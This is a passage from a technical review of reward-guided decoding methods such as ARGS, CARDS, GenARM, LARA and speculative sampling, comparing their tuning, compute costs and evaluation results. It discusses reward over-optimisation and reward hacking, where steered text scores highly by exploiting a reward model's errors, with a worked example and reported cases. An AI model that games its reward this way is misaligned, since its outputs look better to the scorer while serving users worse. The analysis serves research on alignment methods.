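ARGS picks the highest-scoring of the k most likely tokens, so even a very large w can't make it choose a random word from the whole vocabulary. But a token can be among the k most likely and still be very improbable. With k = 10, all ten candidates may be sensible at the start of a sentence, but after "rinse it with cold", the tenth may have a probability below one in ten thousand. A cut-off based on probability, like the one in nucleus sampling, would leave only "water" at that point.

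The failure is different when the reward model is a language model, as in GenARM. There the sampler multiplies the base model's probability for each token by a smaller model's probability raised to the power 1/beta. When this exponent is very large, the base model has little effect, and the output is whatever is most likely under the smaller model. That text may be fluent, but it can't be better than what the smaller model would write alone. Shen and colleagues argue that the smaller model therefore limits how good the output of such methods can be. The formula implies this limit when the exponent is very large, but at an exponent of 1 the two models have equal weight, and the larger one can still rule out a bad token.

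### The settings researchers chose

As Khanov and colleagues increased w on LLaMA-7B, the average reward rose and then fell. Coherence stayed close to that of greedy decoding at w = 0.5 and w = 1, but dropped when w became too large. They chose the values with the highest average reward on validation data, which were w = 1.5 for LLaMA-7B and w = 2 for the OPT models. The OPT models had different reward models and a different dataset.

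They suspect that a large w favours short-term reward at the expense of the answer as a whole. The mathematics supports them, because exact sampling from the reward-tilted distribution could not produce such a fall. Under that distribution, the average reward changes with steering strength as

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(r) \ge 0,$$

so stronger steering never lowers it. The same is true of the single most probable response under the tilt, which is what ARGS-greedy searches for. When a larger w lowers the score from the very reward model that guides the search, the search itself has failed. ARGS has collected reward one token at a time and ended up with a text that the same reward model rates lower.

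Xu and colleagues needed two different values of w when they used ARGS as a baseline for GenARM. On HH-RLHF, they kept the default, w = 1.5. On AlpacaEval 2, which calls for longer answers, they used the Tulu 2 family of open models as base models, and w = 1.5 produced gibberish. They looked for the largest w that avoided this and settled on 0.4.

In their experiment on weak models guiding strong ones, Xu and colleagues used 0.4 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and base models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the lower value also applied when the two models were the same size. They attribute the lower value to the scoring of partial text, but the new reward model may also have had a wider spread of scores. The base model, the reward model and the length of the answers all changed together, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

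The two settings also come from different criteria. Khanov and colleagues chose the w with the highest reward, while Xu and colleagues chose the largest w that still gave readable text. A w chosen for readability may already be harming the answers in less obvious ways, or it may be too weak to help much. In the wine-stain example, w = 0.4 is too weak to change the base model's first choice.

### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

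Over-optimisation can be harder to notice than incoherence, because the text may stay fluent while its reward rises and its quality falls. Over-optimisation happens even with perfect sampling.

To see how, add a fourth answer to the three-answer example from the first section. Answer D is long, friendly and wrong. It recommends scrubbing the shirt in hot water, which sets the stain. The base model writes it once in a thousand times (A's probability falls to 0.699 to make room). The reward model likes the tone and gives it 4 points, though its true quality on the same scale is −1. For A, B and C, the reward and the true quality are the same: 0, 1 and 2. Sampling exactly from the reward-tilted distribution gives these averages:

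| Steering | Average reward | Average true quality | Share of answer D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.1% |
| Beta = 1 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 3% |
| Beta = 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.52 | 36% |
| Beta = 0.25 | 3.96 | −0.95 | 98% |

Mild steering helps because it mostly moves probability from A to B and C. Strong steering concentrates probability on the one option the reward model overrates, so choosing the coefficient by reward alone would select the worst setting in the table.

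Real systems behave the same way, as best-of-N did on maths problems in 2025 experiments by Huang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues warned in 2026 that a decoder that only maximises reward can settle on unnatural text the base model would rarely write, which is partly why their own method samples from the reward-tilted distribution. Li and colleagues report that in one case with Mistral-7B, ARGS raised the score from its own reward model but scored well below the unsteered model on a second one. They list reward hacking, where text scores highly by exploiting the reward model's errors, as a limitation of CARDS too, particularly on prompts unlike the reward model's training data. They say users can switch to a better reward model. This would remove some of the errors, but users would still have to decide how strongly to steer.

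The newest evidence on ARGS is harder to interpret. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, tested it with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. A separate reward model judged the helpfulness of the answers. ARGS made them less helpful than those of the unsteered model, although also less harmful. Chittepu and colleagues blame the use of a full-response reward model on partial text. In support, they point out that controlled decoding, which uses a value function trained on prefixes, did better. (Rashid and colleagues had found the opposite order.)

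There are two other possible explanations. ARGS ran at w = 2 with 50 candidates per step, and that weight may have been too high for that reward model, or ARGS may have over-optimised. A sweep over w that recorded both the guiding reward and the outside score would help to tell these apart. If both scores fell at high w, the search would be failing, and if only the outside score fell, the cause would be over-optimisation.

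Khanov and colleagues chose the w whose answers scored highest on the reward model used for steering. This avoids values of w at which the search breaks down, but it doesn't reveal when the reward model is wrong. Detecting those errors requires comparing answers generated at several values of w, with a judge that wasn't involved in the steering.

### CARDS has the same problem in other settings

CARDS has no w, but its users must choose beta, the reward target r\*, and the entropy threshold. Beta and r\* both depend on the reward model's scale. If every reward became ten times larger, both would have to grow tenfold. If only r\* grew, a segment that fell 0.31 points short and passed 64% of the time would fall 3.1 points short and pass about 1% of the time, making CARDS almost a strict test.

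The entropy threshold depends on the base model instead. If it is too low, CARDS cuts the text into fragments and has to score them much as ARGS does. If it is too high, most segments end only when they reach the length cap. Li and colleagues warn that reproducing their results depends on choosing the threshold well.

CARDS chose beta and r\* by grid search, testing 15 values of beta and three of r\* on LLaMA-7B. The 45 runs took about 72 hours in total. The table below shows some of the results at r\* = 8.5, and its last row shows the separate strict-threshold test. The final column is the average length of a candidate segment, calculated by dividing base-model calls by reward-model calls.

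| Beta | Average reward | Base-model calls | Reward-model calls | Tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.85 | 1,805 | 67 | 27 |
| 0.4 | 8.32 | 1,033 | 39 | 26 |
| 0.7 | 8.71 | 744 | 34 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 7.86 | 720 | 37 | 19 |
| 1.4 | 5.60 | 1,094 | 77 | 14 |
| 2.0 | 3.50 | 1,083 | 112 | 10 |
| Strict test | 9.01 | 1,090 | 47 | 23 |

Li and colleagues conclude that beta works well anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, and that a higher r\* increases both reward and computation. Their table supports the first conclusion but only loosely supports the second. At beta = 0.7, raising r\* from 8.5 to 9.0 increased the calls from 744 to 917 and lowered the average reward to 8.48. Differences of this size may be noise, since the same settings as in the 0.7 row gave a reward of 8.30 with 833 calls in their main test.

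The results at the ends of the table are harder to explain, because they contradict the acceptance rule. A larger beta makes CARDS more likely to keep a segment that falls short of the threshold. As beta grows, CARDS should therefore approach ordinary sampling, which needs only 128 calls and gave an average reward of 5.80. Even at beta = 2.0, if the prompt scores 4 as in the earlier worked example, text of ordinary quality should pass about 30% of the time, which would require roughly 450 calls. The experiment used 1,083 calls, and its average reward was 2.3 points below that of the unsteered model.

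The low reward alone accounts for most of the extra calls. Text that scores only 3.5 is far below the rising threshold, so CARDS would reject most of it and need about 940 calls. But the acceptance rule can't explain why the reward was so low. It accepts high-scoring segments at least as readily as low-scoring ones, so a loose setting should have little effect on the reward in either direction. If misleading prefix scores were the cause, stronger steering at beta = 0.7 should have done more harm, but it did much less.

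The result at the low end is just as odd. Setting beta to 0.1 gave 1.16 points less reward than the strict test and used 66% more base-model calls. The two should give similar results, since at beta = 0.1 a segment 0.3 points short passes only 5% of the time.

One possible explanation is that the experiments also used beta as the sampling temperature for the base model's tokens. That would account for the last column, where candidates shrink steadily from 27 tokens to 10 as beta rises, even though where a segment ends depends on the base model's entropy and not directly on the acceptance rule. At 2.0, the base model would then write erratic, high-entropy text, with short segments and low rewards. At 0.1, it would propose nearly the same segment after every rejection, so resampling would use a lot of computation for little gain. Candidates in the strict test have 23 tokens, close to the 22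 at beta = 0.7, as expected if that test used the usual temperature.

This is a guess. Li and colleagues don't describe such a link, though their list of settings includes top-k sampling with k = 40 and no separate temperature. Repeating the grid with a fixed sampling temperature would settle the question. If the guess is right, the recommended range for beta partly reflects which temperatures work well for generating text, and the effect of beta on acceptance alone remains unknown.

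### Setting the trade-off automatically

Rescaling the rewards removes part of the problem. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues draw four responses from the base model, compute the mean and standard deviation of their rewards, and then express every later reward as a number of standard deviations above or below that mean. Multiplying all the rewards by ten, or adding five to them, then has no effect. One coefficient, 3.5 per standard deviation (a beta of about 0.29), worked with five base models and with reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, accuracy on maths problems stayed between 67.0% and 72.4%.

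Wang and colleagues still had to find the 3.5 by searching on a validation set. A standard deviation estimated from four responses also typically has an error of about 40%, so the real strength of the steering varies from prompt to prompt. Their method scores complete responses, and applying the same rescaling to the candidates in each ARGS step could do harm. Rewards of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 would become as far apart as rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so the steering would be just as strong at steps where the choice of token makes almost no difference.

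Chittepu and colleagues automate a different choice, the balance between helpfulness and harm. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a second model c, the cost model, for harmfulness. The user sets a budget b for the average cost, and the aim is to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \le b.$$

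The solution is again a reward-tilted distribution, with r − λc in place of the reward, where λ sets how much the harm score c counts against the reward r. Chittepu and colleagues prove that raising λ never increases the average harm score, so a simple search can find the right λ. The search raises λ if the average is over the limit and lowers it if the average is under.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to give a helpful but risky answer (reward 3, cost 2) or a safer one (reward 2, cost 0), with beta = 1. At λ = 0, the risky answer has a probability of 73%, and the average cost is 1.46. At λ = 1, these fall to 27% and 0.54. If the budget is 1, the search ends at λ = 0.5, where both answers have a net reward of 2 and are equally likely.

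LARA needs a set of calibration prompts. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000, with 20 responses to each. The base model writes these 40,000 responses once, and the search reweights them for each new λ. Because the calibration prompts may differ from those a deployed model receives, the researchers repeated the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used a value near the top of the resulting range.

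The resulting λ was 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B and 2.0 for Qwen2.5-3B, each with its own budget, so λ, like w, doesn't carry over well between models. It can also be very sensitive to the budget. For the Llama model with best-of-20, tightening the budget from −4.00 to −4.25 raised λ from 0.6 to 1.7. A budget of −4.50 raised it to 17.4, and no λ could meet a budget of −5.00. Whenever a budget was achievable, best-of-20 stayed within it.

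The theory describes the reward-tilted distribution, which best-of-N only approximates, so Chittepu and colleagues are too generous in regarding it as exact for best-of-N. They advise choosing N at least as large as the number of responses per calibration prompt, because a smaller N would make the calibrated λ too harsh. They describe LARA as a heuristic when applied to token-by-token methods such as ARGS.

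With ARGS, the combined score becomes log π_base + w(r − λc). LARA sets λ but not w, so Chittepu and colleagues had to fix w = 2 by hand. The two settings also interact, because the cost has weight wλ. At w = 2, raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 raises that weight from 1.2 to 4 and makes the overall steering stronger. Users also have to supply a cost model, a budget and a value of beta.

When a method samples whole responses from the reward-tilted distribution, a similar search could choose the steering strength. The average reward and the distance from the base model both grow steadily as beta falls, so a user could set a limit on that distance and search for the beta that reaches it. The same search is riskier with ARGS because the average reward rises and then falls as w grows, so two very different values of w can give the same average reward.

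## What each method costs to run

Researchers usually measure the compute used for steering in model calls, where one call is a single forward pass of the base model or the reward model. The CARDS paper reports far fewer calls for CARDS than for ARGS, and much of the difference comes from the number of candidates ARGS had to score. But another group timed both methods and found ARGS 11 times faster.

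### Counting the work in a 128-token answer

Generating 128 tokens without steering takes 128 base-model calls, one per token. ARGS adds k reward-model calls at each token, for a total of 128 + 128k calls, or 1,408 at k = 10 and 5,248 at k = 40. Best-of-N takes 128N base-model calls and N reward-model calls, for a total of 2,580 at N = 20.

The number of model calls CARDS makes depends on how many segments it rejects. If it proposes *a* segments for each one it keeps, and a segment averages L tokens, a 128-token response takes about 128*a* base-model calls and 128*a*/L reward-model calls. Li and colleagues measured 833 base-model calls and 39 reward-model calls per response with LLaMA-7B, so *a* is about 6.5 and L about 21. With Mistral-7B they measured 548 and 27, so *a* is about 4.3.

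Some calls take longer than others, so it also helps to count the passes that must run one after another and the tokens the two models process. The table excludes the prompt and assumes software that reuses earlier computation and scores all the ARGS candidates for a token in one pass.

| Method | Base-model calls | Reward-model calls | Passes in sequence | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
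| Unsteered | 128 | 0 | 128 | 128 |
| ARGS, k = 10 | 128 | 1,280 | 256 | 1,408 |
| ARGS, k = 40 | 128 | 5,120 | 256 | 5,248 |
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 129 | 5,120 |
| CARDS, LLaMA-7B | 833 | 39 | 873 | 1,667 |

When a graphics processor serves one user, it spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, so the number of sequential passes largely determines the speed. ARGS and best-of-20 have a clear advantage over CARDS in this case. When the processor serves many users at once, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the number of tokens matters more. ARGS at k = 10 and CARDS use similar numbers of tokens, though with Mistral-7B CARDS uses fewer, about 1,100.

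The sizes of the two models also matter. If the base model has B parameters and the reward model R, the arithmetic is roughly proportional to 128(B + kR) for ARGS and 833(B + R) for CARDS. With two equal models and k = 10, CARDS needs 18% more. With a 70-billion-parameter base model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, it needs 3.6 times as much, because CARDS discards text that the expensive model wrote. (This assumes that CARDS would still reject segments at the same rate.)

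### The CARDS paper's timings

Li and colleagues timed the methods on HH-RLHF prompts:

| Method | Calls, LLaMA-7B | Minutes per 100 responses | Calls, Mistral-7B | Minutes per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 5,248 | 238.7 | 5,248 | 244.3 |
| Best-of-20 | 2,580 | 234.7 | 2,580 | 236.7 |
| TreeBoN | 902 | 96.2 | 625 | 63.4 |
| CARDS | 873 | 75.8 | 576 | 48.4 |

CARDS took 68% less time than ARGS with LLaMA-7B and 80% less with Mistral-7B. It also took less time than TreeBoN, the tree search that discards weak partial responses, by 21% with LLaMA-7B and 24% with Mistral-7B.

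The ARGS row shows 5,120 reward-model calls for 128 tokens, which means k = 40. Khanov and colleagues used k = 10 for their main results and k = 40 for two printed examples, and found that k = 40 made little difference to the answers. Raising k from 10 to 40 quadruples the number of reward calls. At k = 10, ARGS makes 1.6 times as many calls as CARDS with LLaMA-7B, instead of 6 times as many.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the time ARGS would take at k = 10. Best-of-20 took 141 seconds per response for 2,580 calls, nearly all of them to the base model, so each base-model call took about 55 milliseconds. At that rate, the 128 base-model calls in ARGS would account for 7 of its 143 seconds, leaving 27 milliseconds for each reward call. At k = 10, ARGS would make 1,280 reward calls and take 41 seconds per response, or 68 minutes per hundred, which is slightly faster than CARDS. The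 same calculation for Mistral-7B gives 70 minutes, so CARDS would still be faster there, but by much less.

### Two groups, opposite rankings

Other researchers have timed both methods on HH-RLHF. The figures below are seconds per response.

| Test | k in ARGS | ARGS | CARDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | 40 | 143 | 45 |
| Lin and Zhang, Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 127 | 55 |
| Xu and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | 10 | 7.7 | 87 |

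If ARGS's running time is proportional to its number of calls, the time Lin and Zhang reported would fall to about 54 seconds at k = 10, about the same as CARDS. The result from Xu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the others, because their ARGS run was 18 times faster than the one in the CARDS paper and the smaller k accounts for at most a factor of four.

The rest probably comes from the software. Xu and colleagues used an RTX A6000, which reads about 768 gigabytes per second from its memory. A 7-billion-parameter reward model occupies about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so one pass takes at least 17 milliseconds, and ten separate passes would take at least 170 milliseconds per token. Their whole ARGS step, including the base model, took 60 milliseconds, so the code must have scored the ten candidates together. In the CARDS paper's run, each step took over a second for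 40 candidates, which suggests the code scored them separately or reprocessed the whole text for each one.

Rereading is expensive for ARGS. A transformer can store its intermediate results for earlier tokens, in what engineers call the key-value cache, and then process only the new token. Khanov and colleagues rely on this when they write the cost of a step as

$$T(t) = T_{\text{LM}}(t) + k\,T_r(t+1),$$

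where T_LM and T_r are the times for one base-model and one reward-model call, and t is the length of the text so far. With a cache, each of these times grows in proportion to t. Without one, the attention calculation in each grows with t². For a 100-token prompt, a 128-token answer and k = 10, the reward model processes 1,280 candidate tokens with a cache and about 211,000 without one. CARDS loses much less. Even if each of its 39 checks covered a full-length answer and its prompt, the reward model would process fewer than 9,000 tokens.

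A reward-model call also processes more text in CARDS than in ARGS, because it covers a whole segment, but this takes little extra time. The 21 tokens already exist, so the reward model can process them in one pass, whereas the base model had to generate them one by one. Almost all of CARDS's time therefore goes to the base model, and a smaller reward model helps ARGS more. When Li and colleagues switched to a reward model with 3 billion parameters, the time per hundred responses fell from 239 to 134 minutes for ARGS, still at k = 40. For CARDS it fell from 76 to 47 minutes, mostly because CARDS rejected fewer segments.

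The most favorable timing for ARGS comes from its own paper, where Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS at k = 10 took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding with the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model. Their reward models had only 125 and 350 million parameters. By the arithmetic formula above, ten candidates would multiply the work by 1.5 with the smaller reward model and 2.3 with the larger, so 1.9 is plausible. With a reward model as large as the base model, the formula gives 11, so the reported figure doesn't apply to that case.

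The times reported for best-of-N have a similar problem. The 141 seconds for best-of-20 in the CARDS paper is about how long it would take to generate 20 responses one after another, but a processor can generate them together. Lin and Zhang ran best-of-64 in batches of eight and took 120 seconds per prompt, or 15 seconds per batch. Best-of-16 would take about 30 seconds at that rate, compared with 55 for CARDS. Batching uses more memory, with best-of-64 peaking at 35 gigabytes, compared with 29 for CARDS and 30 for ARGS. Most of this memory holds the weights of the two models.

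CARDS could do the same by drawing eight proposals for a segment at once, putting them in a fixed order, and keeping the first that passes. This would leave the distribution of answers unchanged. If each proposal had a 15% chance of passing, roughly the LLaMA-7B average, about 73% of segments would need only one round, but the base model would write about 11 proposals per segment instead of 6.5.

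### Waiting for a segment to pass

ARGS does the same amount of work at every token, so the time for a response of a given length is predictable. An application can show each token as soon as ARGS picks it. With CARDS, the user sees no text until CARDS accepts a whole segment, and with best-of-N, the user sees nothing until the end.

The time needed to generate a segment varies widely. If every proposal has a 15% chance of passing, a segment takes 6.5 proposals on average, but about one in twenty needs 19 or more. At the speed in the CARDS paper, 6.5 proposals take roughly 7 seconds and 19 take roughly 22. If a difficult prompt cuts the chance to 2%, the average rises to nearly a minute per segment.

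CARDS as published has no upper limit on sampling, since it keeps drawing candidates until one passes. A service would need a cap, like the 20 candidates per block in STARS, and a rule for what to return when none passes within it. The average number of base-model calls also varies with the type of prompt. Using Mistral-7B, Li and colleagues counted 568 calls on HH-RLHF and 718 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. With LLaMA-7B, the count rose to 1,047 on HelpSteer, another set of assistant prompts.

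### Serving several users at once

Batching lets several responses share each read of the weights, but CARDS responses quickly get out of step, because one response's segment may be accepted while another's is rejected and resampled. ARGS responses stay in step, but at k = 10 the reward model must score 80 candidates at each token for a batch of eight users.

Suppose four responses in a batch must all pass before any can continue, and each proposal has a one-in-four chance of passing. A single response would need four rounds on average, but the batch would need 7.7 because it has to wait for the slowest response. If each response instead continues as soon as it passes, their lengths diverge, and the software has to pad the shorter ones with empty tokens.

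Li and colleagues used shared cut points for batches, which lowered the reward and raised the number of base-model calls. The count rose from 568 for a single response to 927 for a batch of four, probably because text cut mid-phrase fails more often.

The higher count doesn't show whether batching saved time. Li and colleagues give no timings for these runs and don't say whether a pass over four responses counts as one call or four. If it counts as four, batching increased the work, but if it counts as one, the batch of four needed 232 passes per response, less than half the original number.

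The CARDS paper suggests iteration-level batching, in which the server rebuilds the batch after every token so that a response can finish without holding up the rest. This could let each response keep its own segment boundaries and avoid the loss of reward that comes from sharing them, but memory use would fluctuate. Iteration-level batching also wouldn't reduce the number of rejected segments.

### One reward pass per token

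With GenARM's token-level reward model, a 128-token answer takes 128 calls each to the language model and the reward model. Xu and colleagues measured 7.28 seconds per response for GenARM and 7.74 for ARGS. The gap is small because their ARGS code scored its ten candidates together. It should widen on a busy server, where scoring the extra candidates uses computing capacity that other requests need.

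The savings are larger when the base model is much bigger than the reward model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model adds about a tenth to the arithmetic of a 70-billion-parameter base model under GenARM, but doubles it under ARGS at k = 10. Developers have to train GenARM's special reward model first, but this takes only slightly longer than training an ordinary one. Xu and colleagues took 12,162 seconds to train theirs and 11,722 to train an ordinary reward model of the same size.

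*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) introduces FaRMA, which keeps the ARGS scoring rule but uses a reward model that outputs one score for each token in the vocabulary. The compute needed for reward scoring no longer depends on k, so considering more candidate tokens adds almost no compute.

### Speculative sampling

Speculative sampling uses a small draft model to speed up a large one. The draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model accepts each token with probability min(1, p_large/p_draft) and replaces the first one it rejects. The output follows the large model's distribution exactly but needs fewer passes through the large model.

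*Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SSS, a method from the same research group as CARDS that steers with the draft model and needs no reward model during generation. The draft model is first tuned on human preferences with DPO. Ordinary speculative sampling would then undo the tuning, because it corrects every departure from the large model. It would also be slow, because tuning the draft lowers the acceptance rate. With OPT models, the rate fell from 33% to 8% in one pairing and from 42% to 13% in another.

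SSS therefore compares the large model with the draft model as it was before the preference tuning:

$$P(\text{accept } v) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{draft, untuned}}(v)}\right).$$

Suppose tuning raised the draft model's probability for "blot" from 0.20 to 0.40, and the base model gives it 0.20. The ordinary rule would accept "blot" half the time, which returns its probability to 0.20. SSS compares the base model's 0.20 with the draft model's 0.20 from before tuning, so it always accepts "blot" and keeps the higher probability.

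Li, Wu and colleagues present a proof that SSS samples from the reward-tilted distribution if the tuned draft model is an exact tilt of the untuned one. The result also requires the products π_base · π_tuned/π_untuned to add up to one at every token, or the replacement tokens won't balance the rejected ones. In general they don't add up to one, so SSS is another approximation.

It is a fast one. These are the times in seconds per response on a single L40S processor:

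| Base model | Unsteered | CARDS | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5 | 45.7 | 10.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 5.5 | 12.9 | 7.8 |
| OPT-13B | 9.5 | 50.1 | 13.6 |

CARDS used reward models as small as the draft models in SSS, so it spent nearly all its time generating and regenerating segments. SSS called Llama-3-8B 86 times per response, compared with 128 times for unsteered generation, but took 65% longer. The 86 calls exclude the draft model's passes. SSS also requires a small draft model that shares the base model's vocabulary, and developers have to retune it whenever the preferences change.

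Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, keep the reward model but use a small model to generate the candidates. Their method approximates the large model's reward-tilted distribution, and it reduced total time by up to 28% on reasoning tests.

### Longer answers

Most of these timings are for answers of 128 tokens. Lin and Zhang also ran timings on two reasoning tests that allow up to 1,024 tokens. Their own method, GGRO, inserts tokens chosen using the reward model's gradient, then writes up to eight versions of the segment and keeps the best. The table gives minutes per 100 prompts.

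| Method | HH-RLHF | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, k = 25 | 211.6 | 637.7 | 1,455.0 |
| Best-of-64 | 200.7 | 1,091.7 | 1,293.3 |
| Whole-response rejection sampling | 99.8 | 339.8 | 566.7 |
| CARDS | 92.4 | 285.9 | 528.3 |
| GGRO | 252.2 | 273.7 | 366.7 |

GGRO is the slowest method in the table on short dialogue and the fastest on long reasoning. Lin and Zhang attribute its speed on reasoning to the higher entropy threshold they used there, which makes interventions rarer. CARDS had the same thresholds, but it can keep rejecting versions of a segment indefinitely, while GGRO stops after eight.

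Both methods are slow. ARGS took over 14 minutes per MMLU-Pro question, and CARDS took more than five. If ARGS's running time fell in proportion to its calls, reducing k to 10 would bring it to about 270 minutes in total on ARC-Challenge, close to CARDS, and 616 minutes on MMLU-Pro, 17% slower than CARDS.

CARDS was also only 7% to 16% faster than whole-response rejection sampling with the same beta and reward target. In the original CARDS experiment with LLaMA-7B, it was 66% faster. The newer base model may produce acceptable full answers often enough that checking them early saves little. In that case, the efficiency of CARDS depends on how far the reward target is above the rewards of the base model's usual answers.

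## Which method gives better answers?

In the CARDS paper, CARDS did better than ARGS on almost every measure. Another group also found CARDS better on LLaMA-7B, but on newer models the ranking changes with the task. The size of the lead also depends on how "better" is defined.

### What each measure misses

The easiest measure to use is the score from the guiding reward model, but it can't reveal that model's own mistakes. A second reward model will catch some of them, but the two may share a flaw, such as scoring long answers too highly. A low score from the second model may also mean only that it learned different preferences.

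A judge such as GPT-4 either scores each answer or picks the better of two. The judge's instructions favour detailed answers in the ARGS paper and in the papers by Li and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. The choice of opponent also affects the result. Xu and colleagues compared best-of-16 with their own method, GenARM, using a win rate corrected for length. Best-of-16 did better against GPT-4, but GenARM did better against a small Tulu 2 model.

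Win-tie rates can make a method look impressive when it is only as good as the one it is compared with. If two methods tie in 90% of their comparisons and split the rest evenly, each has a win-tie rate of 95%.

Safety tests usually count how many harmful requests get a harmful answer. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so a careful test also counts refusals of harmless requests.

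Diversity scores detect repetition, but a string of random words would score close to the maximum. Coherence scores compare the response's meaning with the prompt's, so they measure whether an answer stays on topic, not whether it is fluent. "Shirt wine cotton stain remove red" might get a high coherence score as a reply to the wine-stain question, although it isn't a sentence. Li and colleagues report no direct measure of fluency.

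### The comparison in the CARDS paper

Li and colleagues ran most of their tests on HH-RLHF prompts, with answers of up to 128 tokens. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with GPT-4's, and two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and SafeRLHF.

| Measure | LLaMA-7B, unsteered | ARGS | CARDS | Mistral-7B, unsteered | ARGS | CARDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding reward | 5.80 | 7.85 | 8.30 | 5.05 | 8.85 | 12.49 |
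| GPT-4 score (1–10) | 5.26 | 5.82 | 6.28 | 7.05 | 7.57 | 7.65 |
| Claude 3 score (1–10) | 6.49 | 6.68 | 7.14 | 7.89 | 7.92 | 8.05 |
| Diversity | 0.704 | 0.706 | 0.742 | 0.834 | 0.719 | 0.846 |
| Coherence | 0.872 | 0.831 | 0.856 | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.874 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| Harmful answers, AdvBench | 100% | 96% | 93% | 71% | 67% | 63% |
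| Harmful answers, SafeRLHF | 96% | 94% | 91% | 85% | 90% | 82% |

The comparison in the first row is partly circular, because Li and colleagues set the CARDS reward target just above the reward that ARGS had reached. A different target would have given CARDS a different lead. The paper lists the settings for CARDS but no reward coefficient for ARGS, so readers can't tell how carefully the researchers tuned ARGS.

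The 0.45-point lead on LLaMA-7B is also about as large as the difference between two CARDS runs with the same settings, which averaged 8.30 and 8.71. CARDS again had a higher guiding reward than ARGS on two other sets of prompts, with 8.18 to 7.93 on BeaverTails and 7.51 to 6.55 on HelpSteer.

In one printed example, the CARDS answer scored half a point higher than the ARGS answer, but a reader could reasonably prefer either. The question was whether to lease or buy a car. The answer from the unsteered LLaMA-7B, which scored 4.5, recommended leasing for flexibility and buying otherwise. The ARGS answer scored 8.2. It suggested leasing for two or three years and buying for four to ten, then added the doubtful remark that buying suits people who dislike risk. The CARDS answer scored 8.7. It mentioned that leasing has lower monthly payments and requires returning the car, but its advice on buying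 was circular, since it told people who plan to buy the car to consider buying it.

The judges' scores are more informative. On LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 and Claude 3 both scored CARDS 0.46 points higher than ARGS. On Mistral-7B, CARDS led by only 0.08 and 0.13. When Li and colleagues replaced the Mistral reward model with another of the same size, the GPT-4 score for CARDS rose by 0.14 and the Claude 3 score fell by 0.11. Changing the reward model therefore mattered about as much on Mistral-7B as choosing between ARGS and CARDS.

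The individual scores suggest that steering with ARGS made Mistral-7B's answers slightly better, but the paired comparisons suggest that it made them worse. On Mistral-7B, CARDS had a win-tie rate against ARGS of 98% with GPT-4 as the judge and 99% with Claude 3, compared with 73% and 72% on LLaMA-7B. Its rates against the unsteered Mistral-7B were lower, at 86% and 79%. These rates include draws, so the evidence against ARGS would be weaker if draws were much more common in its comparisons with CARDS.

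ARGS also reduced Mistral's diversity from 0.834 to 0.719, which fits the repetition in the ARGS paper's examples. CARDS kept diversity slightly above the unsteered level on both models. Li and colleagues don't say whether they ran the greedy or the sampling version of ARGS. If they ran the greedy version, some of the lost diversity comes from greedy decoding rather than the reward.

Neither method made LLaMA-7B safe. CARDS gave harmful answers to 93% of the 520 AdvBench requests, compared with 100% for the unsteered model. Both methods choose among continuations that the base model proposes, so they can do little if the model almost never proposes a refusal. Unsteered Mistral-7B refused more often, and CARDS reduced its harmful answers from 71% to 63%. The four-point gap between ARGS and CARDS on that test could be due to chance. On the 200 SafeRLHF requests, ARGS gave more harmful answers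 than unsteered Mistral-7B, and CARDS gave slightly fewer.

The paper also reports average safety scores from 1 to 5, but it doesn't give the scoring rules, so it is unclear which end is safer. On LLaMA-7B, CARDS scored higher than ARGS on AdvBench (4.16 against 3.18) but lower on SafeRLHF (2.77 against 3.05). On Mistral-7B, CARDS also scored higher on AdvBench (3.95 against 3.75) and lower on SafeRLHF (2.37 against 2.46). Each method therefore did better on one set of requests, whichever end is safer. Li and colleagues write that CARDS outperforms every baseline, but on AdvBench with LLaMA-7B, PPO had the highest average (4.38) and ARGS the lowest, so CARDS did not have the best score in either case.

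### What a second reward model found

Li and colleagues also swapped the two reward models for scoring, so the Mistral reward model scored LLaMA-7B's answers and the LLaMA reward model scored Mistral-7B's.

| Base model | Scored by | Unsteered | ARGS | CARDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Its guide | 5.80 | 7.85 | 8.30 |
| LLaMA-7B | The other reward model | 1.58 | 2.94 | 3.89 |
| Mistral-7B | Its guide | 5.05 | 8.85 | 12.49 |
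| Mistral-7B | The other reward model | 6.05 | 2.05 | 6.14 |

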